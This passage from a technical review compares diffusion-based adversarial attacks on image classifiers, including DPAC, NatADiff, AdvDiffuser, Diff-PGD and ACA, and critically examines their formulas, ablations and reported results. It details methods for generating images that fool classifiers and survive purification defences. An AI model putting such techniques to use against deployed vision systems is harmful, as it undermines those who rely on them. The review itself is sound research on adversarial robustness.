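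The two papers also report different results for purification. Huang and Tang found that DiffPure lowered success against Inception-v3 by 18.7 percentage points for ScoreAdv, 20.4 for AdvDiff and 51.2 for PGD. They attribute the smaller drops to the repeated alternation of denoising and adversarial shifts. Dai and colleagues found that DiffPure cut AdvDiff's success against ResNet50 by 58 points, from 99.8% to 41.6%. The classifiers and the definitions of success differ, and a large gap remains unexplained, so neither AdvDiff figure reliably shows how well guided images survive purification.

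Huang and Tang's classification attack computes the gradient at the noisy sample, as AdvDiff does. For face recognition, they compute it at the clean-image estimate instead, because the recognition model was trained on clean images and would not behave normally on noisy ones. The same reasoning applies to an ImageNet classifier. They do not compare the two inputs on the same task, but they report that applying the guidance to more of the final steps raises the success rate and can lower image quality.

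## Keeping guided images close to what the diffusion model would produce

Giving the classifier a clean-image estimate instead of a noisy sample fixes its input, but its gradient still points in whatever direction raises the target label's probability fastest. Following that direction may lead to images the diffusion model would never have produced. Two recent attacks, DPAC and NatADiff, change the guidance to address this problem. The problem first came up in ordinary, non-adversarial guidance.

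### Gradients that raise the score without improving the image

Ho and Salimans used their classifier-free method to test whether classifier guidance scores well only because it acts as an adversarial attack. Their method uses no classifier gradient, yet it trades Inception score against FID much as classifier guidance does. Good scores therefore don't require an adversarial gradient, though classifier guidance may still use one.

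Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, studied training-free guidance, in which a ready-made classifier trained on clean photographs guides sampling through the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. They used a ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", plotted the classifier's loss at each step, and compared it with the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. The guided loss fluctuated early in sampling and then fell quickly. It reached a low value even in a run where the guidance failed, so a low loss does not show that the image has improved.

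Shen and colleagues explain this by how smooth the classifier is. Averaging a loss over random noise smooths it. If the loss never exceeds $C$ in size, then after averaging over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma_t$ it can change by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma_t^2}}$$

per unit of change in the image. That is about $0.9\,C$ at $\sigma_t=0.9$ and $8\,C$ at $\sigma_t=0.1$. A classifier trained on clean photographs has no such limit, so a tiny change to the image can cause a large drop in the loss. Training on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did, brings a classifier closer to the smooth case, although the limit strictly applies to the averaged loss and weakens towards the end of sampling.

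Shen and colleagues compared classifiers by following each one's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background, without the diffusion model. The accumulated gradient resembled the target, a cockerel or a goldfinch, with the noise-trained classifier but not with the ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained classifier also gave recognisable pictures. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses this property of adversarially trained classifiers to improve generation.

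Shen and colleagues' own remedy needs no retraining. They apply several random transformations to the clean-image estimate, such as shifts, resizing, colour changes and cut-out patches, and average the classifier's gradients over the results. Averaging tends to cancel adversarial patterns that work only at one exact position, while preserving real features. With ten transformations, the colour and shape of the target began to appear in ResNet-50's accumulated gradient. In a separate test of text guidance on ImageNet, their method scored 27.7 for agreement between image and prompt, against 25.9 for the best earlier method. They guided with one version of the image-text model CLIP and scored with another, so that being adversarial to the first version would raise an image's score less. The method also used a new step-size rule, so the gain cannot be attributed to the transformations alone.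 They add that adversarial gradients cannot be eliminated entirely without training.

An attacker succeeds when the classifier mislabels an image that still shows its true class. Adversarial gradients cause problems for the attacker when strong guidance visibly damages the image or when the change fools only the classifier that supplied the gradient.

### What the diffusion model predicts

The diffusion model can make this damage worse. The models described so far predict noise, but others directly predict the finished image or a "velocity", the difference between the image and the noise. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared the three. The "manifold" in the title is the set of realistic images, a thin region within the space of all possible pixel arrays.

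They use a simple mixture, $z=a\,x+(1-a)\,\epsilon$, where $a$ is the weight on the image $x$ and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The clean-image estimate then inherits the network's error, multiplied by a factor that depends on the prediction target:

- $(1-a)/a$ for a predicted noise,
- $1-a$ for a predicted velocity,
- $1$ for a predicted image.

When $a=0.1$, the factors are 9 for noise prediction, 0.9 for velocity prediction and 1 for direct image prediction. The amplification in noise prediction makes early clean-image estimates crude, and it is largest while the overall layout of the image takes shape. These factors alone would make velocity slightly better than direct image prediction. Lee and Lee's case for image prediction also depends on the size of the network's errors. Errors in predicted noise grow with the square root of the number of pixel dimensions, while errors in a predicted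 image grow with the square root of the much smaller number of dimensions along which real images vary.

In a toy experiment, Lee and Lee trained three small networks, identical except for the prediction target, on points scattered around two crossed lines and embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They then applied strong classifier guidance and counted the samples that stayed close to the lines, using a threshold that 95% of the real data meets. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples stayed close with image prediction, 21.5% with velocity prediction and 0.5% with noise prediction.

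The larger test guided ImageNet models towards 143 species of birds, with 64 images per species at each guidance strength. One classifier supplied the gradient and another judged the images. Lee and Lee also computed Child FID, the FID between the guided images and real photographs of the requested species. When about 26.6% of the images passed the second classifier, Child FID was 32.9 for JiT-H, which predicts images, 34.7 for SiT, which predicts velocity, and 38.1 for DiT, which predicts noise. Under stronger guidance, DiT's pass rate rose to 29.6%, above JiT-H's 26.0%, but many of its images repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds, which classifier accuracy alone would not have revealed.

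JiT-H also differs from DiT in its architecture and works on pixels instead of latents, as Lee and Lee acknowledge. In their closest comparisons, which keep the working space the same, SiT did better than DiT on latents and JiT-H did better than a velocity model on pixels. Their guidance always aimed at a class that people were supposed to see, so the results do not establish that image prediction would make a better attack. They do suggest caution about AdvDiff and similar attacks, which use models that predict noise.

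### Removing the part of the gradient along the score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, keep the noise-predicting model and change the direction of the push. (They are a different team from the Lee and Lee of the previous paragraphs.) Their method relies on the score, $s=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, the direction in which the model's probability density rises fastest at noise level $t$. The noise prediction supplies it, since $s$ is approximately $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. DPAC splits the classifier's gradient $w$ into a part along the score and a part across it, and keeps only the part across:

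$$u=w-\frac{w\cdot s}{s\cdot s}\,s$$

Two dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Suppose that the model's distribution is a round Gaussian with variance 1, centred at the origin. The score at any point is then the arrow back to the centre, so at $x=(3,4)$ it is $s=(-3,-4)$. Let the classifier's gradient there be $w=(4,2)$. Then $w\cdot s=-20$ and $s\cdot s=25$, and the gradient splits into

- $(2.4,\ 3.2)$ along the score's line, pointing away from the centre,
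- $(1.6,\ -1.2)$ across it.

The sample starts at distance 5 from the centre. Adding a tenth of $w$ moves it to 5.40, where the model's density is lower. Adding a tenth of only the part of $w$ perpendicular to the line from the centre to the sample moves it to 5.004, so it stays almost on the same circle of equal density.

The projection weakens the attack. To first order, a step of length 1 along $w$ raises the classifier's objective by $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5$, while a step of length 1 perpendicular to the score raises it by only 2. In this example, DPAC would need more than twice the distance for the same gain.

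The distribution can also change even if each sample stays at the same density. A field of pushes $v$ leaves a density $p$ unchanged, to first order, if $\nabla\cdot(p\,v)=p\,(v\cdot s+\nabla\cdot v)$ is zero. The projection makes $v\cdot s$ zero, but not necessarily $\nabla\cdot v$. In the Gaussian example, every sample could slide around its own circle and gather on one side, which would change the distribution without moving any sample to a less dense region. Lee and colleagues call the projection a first-order surrogate for the exact one, which would take too much computation.

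### DPAC's theorem and its assumptions

The theory measures how far guidance disturbs the whole sampling run. If $u_t$ is the push at time $t$, multiplied by the sampler's noise coefficient $g(t)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the guided runs and the unguided ones (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\,\mathbb E\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt$$

Lee and colleagues call the right-hand side the control energy. They then show that a small energy puts an upper limit on the FID between guided and unguided images. The argument assumes that:

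- the sampler adds noise throughout, so $g(t)>0$;
- the drift and score change smoothly, and the push has finite energy;
- the model's final distribution satisfies Talagrand's inequality, which lets a small divergence guarantee a small transport distance between distributions;
- FID's feature network is smooth, and its features are close to Gaussian.

The result is an upper bound on the FID that is not intended to be numerically tight. Lowering the energy lowers this bound but does not necessarily lower the FID.

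Among pushes that preserve the distribution, the push across the score achieves a given classification gain with the least energy. Without that restriction, the lowest-energy push follows $w$ itself. In the two-dimensional example, a gain of 4 takes a step of length 0.89 along $w$ but a step of length 2 across the score. The theorem therefore justifies the projection only if we have already decided that the distribution must be preserved.

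DPAC as implemented departs further from the theory. At each of the last 20% of steps, it first denoises the sample as usual. It then computes the classifier's gradient at the result, removes the part along the score, rescales the remainder to length 1 and moves the sample a chosen distance $\eta$ along it. The fixed distance avoids the numerical instability of raw gradients, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the energy formula no longer applies directly. The experiments also use DDIM, which in its usual form adds no noise and so violates the first assumption.

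### DPAC's results

Lee and colleagues compared DPAC with their reimplementation of AdvDiff, which injected its gradient in the same way, so that the two methods differed in direction. They generated 1,300 images in 100 ImageNet classes with a latent diffusion model and 200 DDIM steps, and counted an image as a success only if ResNet-50 assigned it the chosen target label.

| Scale $\eta$ | Success, raw gradient | FID, raw gradient | Success, DPAC | FID, DPAC |
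|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 50.1% | 35.74 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 100% | 33.90 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 99.6% | 44.89 |

DPAC clearly protects image quality at high strength, but the raw gradient already succeeds every time at a scale of 1, so an attacker has little reason to use a scale of 10. At useful strengths, the FIDs are within about one point of each other, and the best scores, 33.90 and 34.66, differ by only 0.76. The sample of 1,300 images is small for FID, though using the same random noise for both methods makes the comparison steadier.

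An ablation gives a rough idea of how much such differences in FID mean. Lee and colleagues tried a second version of the projection that weights every dot product by $1/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. The weight cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the two versions are mathematically the same apart from a tiny stabilising constant. Even so, their FIDs at scale 10 with 50 sampling steps were 35.05 and 34.74.

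Lee and colleagues also report that DPAC uses about 66% less energy than the raw gradient at every scale. They calculate this energy before rescaling the push to length 1, so it does not measure how far the sample moves. The advantage disappears at similar success rates, as the two-dimensional example would predict. The raw gradient reached 97.1% with an energy of 10.0, and DPAC reached 97.9% with 13.5.

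### Adding features of the target class

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) focus more on transfer to other classifiers in *NatADiff*. They observe that plain adversarial guidance barely changes the generated image, so the attack amounts to a small perturbation, and such perturbations often fail on other classifiers. But ordinary photographs that one classifier gets wrong often fool several, probably because the classifiers have learned the same misleading cues. In one example, ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough, and its gradient for that label is concentrated on the bus and the snow.

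NatADiff tries to put such cues into the image on purpose. Alongside the prompt for the true class $y$, it uses a second prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger" for a tiger that the classifier should label as toilet paper. Writing $v_y$ for the difference between the noise predictions with and without the first prompt, and $v_{\mathrm{both}}$ for the same difference with the second, the guided noise prediction is

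$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\mathrm{both}}-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat g$$

Here $\hat g$ is the classifier's gradient scaled to length 1, $s$ is now its strength rather than the score, and $\mu$ controls the mixing of the classes. With the values Collins and colleagues used, $\omega=\rho=7.5$ and $\mu=0.2$, the true-class direction has weight 6 and the combined direction has weight 1.5.

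NatADiff also gives the classifier several transformed copies of the decoded clean-image estimate, much as in Shen and colleagues' method. This weakens perturbations that work only at one exact position. NatADiff also uses time-travel sampling. After a denoising step, it adds noise to return to the previous level and denoises again, which gives the model a chance to repair the image. It does this five times per step between steps 800 and 500 of the 1,000-step schedule. Classifier guidance begins at step 700, and if the image fails to fool the classifier, NatADiff tries again with a larger $s$, up to five attempts in total.

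Collins and colleagues tested these parts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and randomly chosen target classes. Removing the transformations lowered the average success rate over nine classifiers, including the surrogate, from 56.8% to 48.7%, although success against ResNet-50 rose from 96.9% to 98.7%. The transformations therefore help transfer, but they also worsened FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7 to 66.5. They brought the images closer to ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers get wrong, lowering FID from 81.7 to 77.3.

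The combined prompt contributed less at the chosen setting, $\mu=0.2$. Average success was 52.1% with $\mu=0$, 56.8% with $\mu=0.2$ and 69.5% with $\mu=0.5$. Inception score and FID against ordinary photographs were also better at 0.5 than at 0.2. Collins and colleagues kept 0.2 because larger values sometimes produced both objects or replaced the true class, so a prediction counted as a mistake may be correct. The wording of the prompt mattered little. Average success ranged from 54.7% to 62.4% across eight versions, with 150 images each.

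In two-dimensional plots of internal ResNet-50 features for 12 pairs of classes, the NatADiff images formed clusters between the real images of the two classes, which is consistent with guiding them towards the boundary between the classes. This evidence is limited because ResNet-50 also supplied the attack's gradient, so some movement towards the target class in its features would be expected anyway.

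For the strength of classifier guidance, they generated 50 images at each setting, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Strength $s$ | Success against ResNet-50 | Average over nine classifiers | Inception score | FID against ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 33.6% | 4.4 | 233.5 |
| 50 | 62% | 42.2% | 4.3 | 242.4 |
| 100 | 86% | 51.6% | 4.5 | 266.5 |
| 200 | 96% | 66.9% | 4.7 | 319.0 |

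Success and FID both rise with guidance strength, while the Inception score hardly changes. Collins and colleagues conclude that stronger guidance reduces the variety of the images. This is plausible, but neither score measures variety separately, and 50 images are very few for either. The settings listed for $s=50$ match those of the main experiment, where success against ResNet-50 was 96.9%, compared with 62% in the ablation. The main experiment's repeated attempts at higher strength may explain the gap, if the ablation left them out.

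Strong guidance damaged the images more clearly when the surrogate was the vision transformer ViT-H. Raising $s$ from 100 to 200 increased success against ViT-H from 52% to 86% but lowered the Inception score from 3.9 to 2.9. In the main experiment, targeted attacks on ViT-H also left visible artifacts, which Collins and colleagues acknowledge artificially raised the success rate. They got better images by targeting the class whose name was most similar to the true class's name, as measured with CLIP's text encoder. This lowered FID from 88.0 to 53.9 while success against ViT-H stayed above 98%.

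## Ordinary attack steps followed by denoising

DPAC and NatADiff change the guidance so that it damages the image less. Another group of attacks keeps the ordinary PGD step and relies on the diffusion model to repair the image afterwards. Because a diffusion model learns to remove noise, it should strip out the conspicuous, noise-like part of a perturbation and leave the part that resembles real image content, which should still fool the classifier. AdvDiffuser takes PGD steps after each denoising step of a full sampling run. Diff-PGD runs PGD on a photograph but computes the loss on a copy that has been slightly noised and then denoised.

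### How AdvDiffuser works

Xinquan Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed *AdvDiffuser* to avoid two weaknesses of earlier unrestricted attacks. (Yuhang Chen's team wrote the query-based attack mentioned above.) Attacks that change a GAN's noise vector tend to alter the picture's high-level content, which people notice. Attacks that limit a perceptual distance such as LPIPS depend on choosing the right distance. AdvDiffuser changes pixels directly and uses the diffusion model to keep the result natural.

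Each step of the reverse process has three parts:

1. The diffusion model denoises the current image for the true label $y$. Call the result $u_0$.
2. PGD looks for a nearby image that the victim gets wrong. At each iteration, if the victim already mislabels $u_i$, the search stops. Otherwise it computes

$$u_{i+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon_t}\big(u_i+\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{u_i}\mathcal L(f(u_i),y)\big),\qquad \varepsilon_t=\lambda\beta_t$$

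3. If there is a reference photograph, a mask blends its main object back into the image. The result goes to the next denoising step.

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon_t}$ keeps the image within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon_t$ of $u_0$. The scale $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so the perturbation stays smaller than the noise of that step and shrinks as sampling proceeds. AdvDiff's perturbation also shrinks with the step's variance, but it keeps the gradient's size, which AdvDiffuser's sign function discards.

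The formula has no step size, so adding the sign of the gradient changes every pixel value by 1. For a 256-by-256 colour image, this is a Euclidean distance of about 443, and the projection then pulls the image back to a radius below 1. Each iteration therefore ends on the edge of the permitted region, and further iterations mostly change the direction of the perturbation.

The stopping rule also affects when the attack acts. Early in sampling the image is mostly noise, and a classifier trained on clean photographs will probably mislabel it even without an attack, in which case the search stops before taking a step. Most of the attack should therefore happen late, once the classifier can recognise the object, although the permitted radius is small by then.

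### The saliency mask

The mask comes from Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that support a classifier's decision. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from a late convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map. The average gradient over a map becomes that map's weight. Adding up the weighted maps and keeping only the positive values gives a coarse heat map of the regions that raise the score for the class. Chen and colleagues compute it on the reference photograph $x_0$ for the true label, using the victim itself, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. With this mask $m$, the blend is

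$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\mathrm{obj}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot \hat x_{t-1},\qquad x^{\mathrm{obj}}_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x_0,\ (1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})I\big)$$

where $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the result of the PGD search and $x^{\mathrm{obj}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with noise added to match the current step. At the last step the added noise is zero, so wherever $m=1$ the finished image is an exact copy of the photograph.

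Even low mask values have a strong effect because the blending happens at every step. If we ignore what the denoiser does in between, a pixel with $m=0.01$ keeps 99% of its generated value each time, so after 400 steps the generated content has only about 2% of its initial weight. Only regions where the heat map is almost exactly zero can change freely. This may explain why AdvDiffuser's images stay so close to their originals even though sampling begins from pure noise.

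The mask protects the parts of the image the victim classifier relies on, which may not be the object itself. If a classifier recognises boats mainly by the surrounding water, the mask would preserve the water and leave the boat open to change. ScoreAdv uses the same blend with a ScoreCAM heat map, which needs no gradient. Huang and Tang chose ScoreCAM because the gradients in Grad-CAM can vanish or become unstable.

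When given no photograph, AdvDiffuser sets the mask to zero and generates an image from the label alone. Chen and colleagues compare this mode with a GAN-based attack on celebrity faces.

### AdvDiffuser's results on photographs

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used 400 denoising steps, a scale $\lambda$ of 0.4 and up to 25 attack iterations per step. That is at most 10,000 classifier gradients per image, though the stopping rule should reduce the number considerably. They attacked 1,000 photographs in the white-box setting and compared AdvDiffuser with two geometry-aware attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that works. One uses PGD on pixels, and the other uses a feature-space attack, which alters the style of the image. The table shows the remaining accuracy (%) of three adversarially trained models. The first column of results is for the best known attack that changes no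 pixel by more than 4/255.

| Victim | Pixel limit 4/255 | AdvDiffuser | Geometry-aware, PGD | Geometry-aware, feature-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman) | 38.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 34.9 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 29.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Adversarial training protected these models considerably from small pixel changes but hardly at all from AdvDiffuser. The geometry-aware attacks also reduced accuracy to 5.6% or less, so AdvDiffuser's advantage over them is mainly that it changes the image less. Its LPIPS was 0.05 on all three models, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the geometry-aware attacks. Its SSIM was 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.59 to 0.80, and its FID was 25.9 to 27.2, compared with 48.9 to 69.4.

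Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of each attack on Engstrom's ResNet-50. At equal success rates, AdvDiffuser did better on all three of these measures, but its largest change to any single pixel was greater. Its perturbations followed the shapes in the image, while the geometry-aware PGD attack left noise that was easy to see in plain areas such as the sky.

It is hard to credit all of this to the attack steps because two comparisons are missing. The results do not include the victim classifiers' accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so they may have already misclassified some of them. The results also do not include photographs regenerated through the same mask without PGD, which might fool a robust classifier some of the time.

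The CIFAR-10 results are weaker, and the paper presents them confusingly. The table is labelled as showing attack success rates, but AdvDiffuser's figure for an undefended WideResNet is 0.27%. Chen and colleagues describe their attack as highly successful, so the numbers only make sense as the accuracy remaining after the attack. If so, AdvDiffuser left 9.8%, 11.1% and 11.8% accuracy on three of the most robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, while the geometry-aware PGD attack left 80% to 83%. About one image in ten still received the right label under AdvDiffuser, which falls short of the success rates near 100% reported in the abstract for the most robust models. Chen and colleagues used milder settings on CIFAR-10 (100 steps, a scale of 0.1 and one attack iteration per step), which may partly explain the weaker results.

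They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on AdvDiffuser's versions of photographs. It scored 81.8% on clean images, compared with 94.7% for the same architecture after normal training. It kept 35.6% accuracy under an attack that limits LPIPS, while a model with conventional adversarial training fell to 0%. It kept only 8.0% under pixel changes of up to 8/255, against 33.4% for the conventional adversarially trained model, and 1.5% under an attack that warps the image slightly. Chen and colleagues say that training with AdvDiffuser gives some robustness to every attack they tried, but this overstates the result for the warping attack.

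### Diff-PGD

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, keep PGD almost unchanged and alter only what the classifier sees. An ordinary PGD perturbation moves a photograph away from the distribution of natural images, which makes the change both visible and easy for a purification defence to remove. Diff-PGD therefore passes the image through SDEdit before computing the loss. SDEdit is an editing method that adds noise up to step $K$ and then denoises for $K$ steps. With $D_K$ for this operation, the update is

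$$x'\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x'+a\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L(f(D_K(x')),y)\big)$$

The gradient passes back through the denoising steps, which steers the attack toward perturbations that the denoiser will keep. This takes a lot of computation, so Xue and colleagues also tried an approximation of the gradient that takes less. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Diff-PGD as a pixel perturbation followed by diffusion-based translation. That description fits the final output but omits that every gradient is computed through the denoiser.

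The main experiments allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255, with 10 iterations of size 2/255. The sampler had 50 steps and $K=3$, which corresponds to roughly step 60 of 1,000. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the noise at that step has a weight of only about 0.2, so the denoiser can change fine texture but hardly the content. A larger $K$ lets the diffusion model change more but uses more memory. Xue and colleagues report that 10% to 30% of the schedule works well, but their main setting is only 6%.

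Diff-PGD produces two images. The perturbed image $x^n$ stays within the pixel limit and looks noisier. Its denoised version $x^n_0=D_K(x^n)$ looks more natural, but the projection does not limit its distance from the photograph. The method therefore falls between the traditional and unrestricted definitions of an adversarial example.

With 250 ImageNet validation photographs and ResNet-50 as the victim, Diff-PGD reached a high success rate after more than five iterations. It also fooled the vision transformers ViT-B and BEiT-L at least 99.6% of the time, even at a limit of 8/255. Xue and colleagues then placed a purifier in front of the classifier, using five noising and denoising steps where the attack had used two:

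| Image | Success on ResNet-50 with purifier | Success on four other networks with purifier |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 35% | 17% to 26% |
| Diff-PGD, $x^n$ | 88% | 28% to 38% |
| Diff-PGD, $x^n_0$ | 72% | 36% to 37% |

The ResNet-50 figures are less surprising given that Diff-PGD optimises its images to survive the kind of denoising that the purifier performs. The other four networks are a better test of whether its advantage carries over. Diff-PGD still does better than PGD on each of them, though most of its images no longer fool the classifier.

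In a test of how visible the perturbations are, 87 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, saw a clean photograph, its PGD version and its Diff-PGD version for each of ten ImageNet images. They could select as many as they found realistic, and they selected the Diff-PGD versions more often than the PGD ones. PGD is fairly easy to beat in this comparison because a PGD perturbation of 16/255 leaves visible patterns.

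### Choosing the region and the style

Diff-PGD also has a regional version, Diff-rPGD, which uses a mask in the opposite way from AdvDiffuser. The attacker chooses the region to perturb, and the rest of the photograph must stay unchanged. At each denoising step, Diff-rPGD replaces the area outside the region with a copy of the original noised to the same level, so that the denoiser fits the new patch to its surroundings. Xue and colleagues tested this with random squares spanning 40% of the image's height and width. In their examples, the patch from ordinary PGD stood out, while the patch from Diff-rPGD blended in better.

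The style version starts from a reference image, such as a rusty surface for a car door. AdvCam, an earlier attack of this kind, optimises style, realism and misclassification together, with loss weights that are hard to balance. Xue and colleagues use two stages instead. The first alters the chosen region, without using a classifier, until its feature statistics in a VGG-19 network match those of the reference. In the second, Diff-rPGD makes the styled image adversarial, and its denoising also removes some artifacts left by the style transfer. The evidence for this version consists of example images.

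A version for printed patches drops the pixel limit and averages the loss over random changes in the patch's size, position, lighting and background. With a printed picture of an apple placed next to a computer mouse, the classifier output "artichoke". With a printed picture of a cat on a backpack, it output the intended label, "Yorkshire terrier". Xue and colleagues photographed each from ten more camera positions but tested only these two objects.

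### Whether PGD steps damage sampling

Dai and colleagues object that PGD steps change a sampling process designed to draw from a particular distribution, without a theory of what distribution results. They also object that the denoiser undoes part of each step. This problem affects AdvDiffuser, but Diff-PGD largely avoids it because its gradient takes the denoiser into account.

Their evidence comes from an ImageNet comparison on a latent diffusion model. Precision here is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones in a feature space, so low precision indicates unrealistic images.

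| Sampling | FID | Inception score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.3 | 385.5 | 0.94 |
| AdvDiff | 16.2 | 343.8 | 0.90 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 22.8 | 220.8 | 0.85 |
| AdvDiffuser | 26.8 | 206.8 | 0.70 |

AdvDiffuser is an untargeted attack that pushes the image away from its true label, so the untargeted version of AdvDiff is the fairer comparison. It closes more than half of the gap in FID and most of the gap in Inception score. The remaining difference in precision, 0.85 against 0.70, is the best support for the objection. However, Dai and colleagues reimplemented AdvDiffuser and moved it from a pixel model to a latent one. Images from their version had an LPIPS of 0.21 in their test, against 0.03 to 0.05 in the original paper, so the two versions may behave quite differently.

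The evidence on transfer is also inconsistent. Dai and colleagues found that images made against ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 20.0% of the time with AdvDiffuser and 14.9% with AdvDiff. They suggest that the cross-entropy gradient used in PGD transfers better between classifiers. Huang and Tang, who also object to PGD steps, found the reverse. Their images made against ResNet-50 fooled nine other classifiers 45.6% of the time on average with AdvDiffuser and 49.7% with AdvDiff.

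No published study compares update rules with the model, mask and strength held fixed. Lee and colleagues left AdvDiffuser and Diff-PGD out of the DPAC experiments, saying that both edit existing photographs, although AdvDiffuser can also start from noise. Their experiments do include fixed-length guidance steps, as in PGD. FID worsened sharply only at the highest scales, so such steps seem to do little harm until they become large.

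Dai and colleagues propose replacing the PGD gradient in AdvDiffuser with the guidance from their own method, AdvDiff. ScoreAdv comes close to that combination, since it uses AdvDiff's update with a saliency mask. With a Grad-CAM mask, ScoreAdv succeeded against ResNet-50 92.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% in the same paper for AdvDiffuser, which also uses Grad-CAM. Replacing PGD made a difference of about one percentage point, and ScoreAdv's repeated adjustment of the starting noise could account for that.

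## Optimizing the noise that reconstructs a given photograph

AdvDiffuser and Diff-PGD change pixels and rely on the denoiser to keep the image realistic. An attacker can instead recover a photograph's starting noise by DDIM inversion, change that noise slightly, and generate the image again. The diffusion model produces every candidate image, so the result should still look like a photograph, even if the sky has changed colour or a strawberry has changed shape.

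Zhaoyu Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) argued for this approach in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* and built an attack called ACA (Adversarial Content Attack). (Their team is separate from Xinquan Chen's, which built AdvDiffuser.) They argue that earlier unrestricted attacks fix in advance what may change. ColorFool, for example, mainly recolours regions where its designers expected people not to notice, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) takes its colours from one dataset of scenes. These limits keep the images natural but leave less room to find changes that fool other classifiers. A diffusion model trained on millions of photographs already covers a wide range of natural images, so a search through its latents can combine changes in shape, texture and colour. DiffAttack and SCA also begin by inverting a photograph, but DiffAttack acts on the attention maps as well and SCA uses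 a different inversion.

### Image Latent Mapping

The first stage of ACA finds noise that reproduces the photograph accurately. BLIP-2, a captioning model, writes a prompt $C$ for the image. ACA then runs 50 steps of DDIM inversion and records the latents as $z^*_0,\dots,z^*_T$. The guidance scale is 1, so the inversion uses only the prediction conditioned on the prompt.

Simply running the sampler forward from $z^*_T$ does not reconstruct the photograph well, because Stable Diffusion normally generates with a guidance scale of 7.5, which magnifies small errors. At that scale, classifier-free guidance weights the prediction with the prompt by 7.5 and the prediction without it by −6.5. If the two predictions are wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the guided prediction is wrong by 0.14. Over 50 steps, such errors build up into visible artifacts.

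ACA corrects them with null-text inversion, a technique from image editing. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and tunes the numerical embedding of the empty prompt, with a separate embedding $\varnothing_t$ for each step. Starting from $\bar z_T=z^*_T$, it minimises

$$\big\|z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,t,C,\varnothing_t)\big\|^2$$

with 10 gradient updates, takes the denoising step using the tuned embedding, and moves on to the next step. That makes 500 updates per photograph, after which the guided sampler follows the recorded path back to the original.

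Chen and colleagues checked that reconstruction alone does not fool classifiers. The average error rate across ten ImageNet classifiers was 6.83% on the original photographs and 7.36% on the reconstructions, so nearly all of the attack's success must come from the search that follows. A weakness of the correction is that the embeddings are tuned to one path, and the search immediately moves the sampler off it.

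### Adversarial Latent Optimization

The second stage keeps the caption and the tuned embeddings fixed and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the starting noise. With $\Omega$ for the whole denoising run and $f$ for the surrogate classifier, it maximises

$$\mathcal L_{ce}\big(f(\bar z_0),y\big)-\beta\,\|\bar z_0-z_0\|^2,\qquad \bar z_0=\Omega(\bar z_T+\delta),\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa$$

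The first term rewards misclassification. The second penalises distance from the original photograph, with $\beta=0.1$ and the squared difference averaged over entries. The formula omits the decoder. The bound $\kappa=0.1$ limits the change to each entry of the starting noise to about a tenth of a standard deviation, since the entries have a standard deviation of about 1.

Each of the 10 iterations generates an image, computes the gradient of the loss and updates a running total:

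$$g_k=\mu\,g_{k-1}+\frac{\nabla\mathcal L}{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_1},\qquad \delta_k=\Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

ACA applies PGD with momentum to the noise instead of the pixels. With $\mu=1$, every past gradient counts as much as the newest one, so one unusual gradient is unlikely to reverse the direction of the search. With a step size of $\eta=0.04$, a noise entry reaches the bound after three steps in the same direction. To avoid storing 50 denoising steps in memory, ACA treats the derivative through all of them as a constant.

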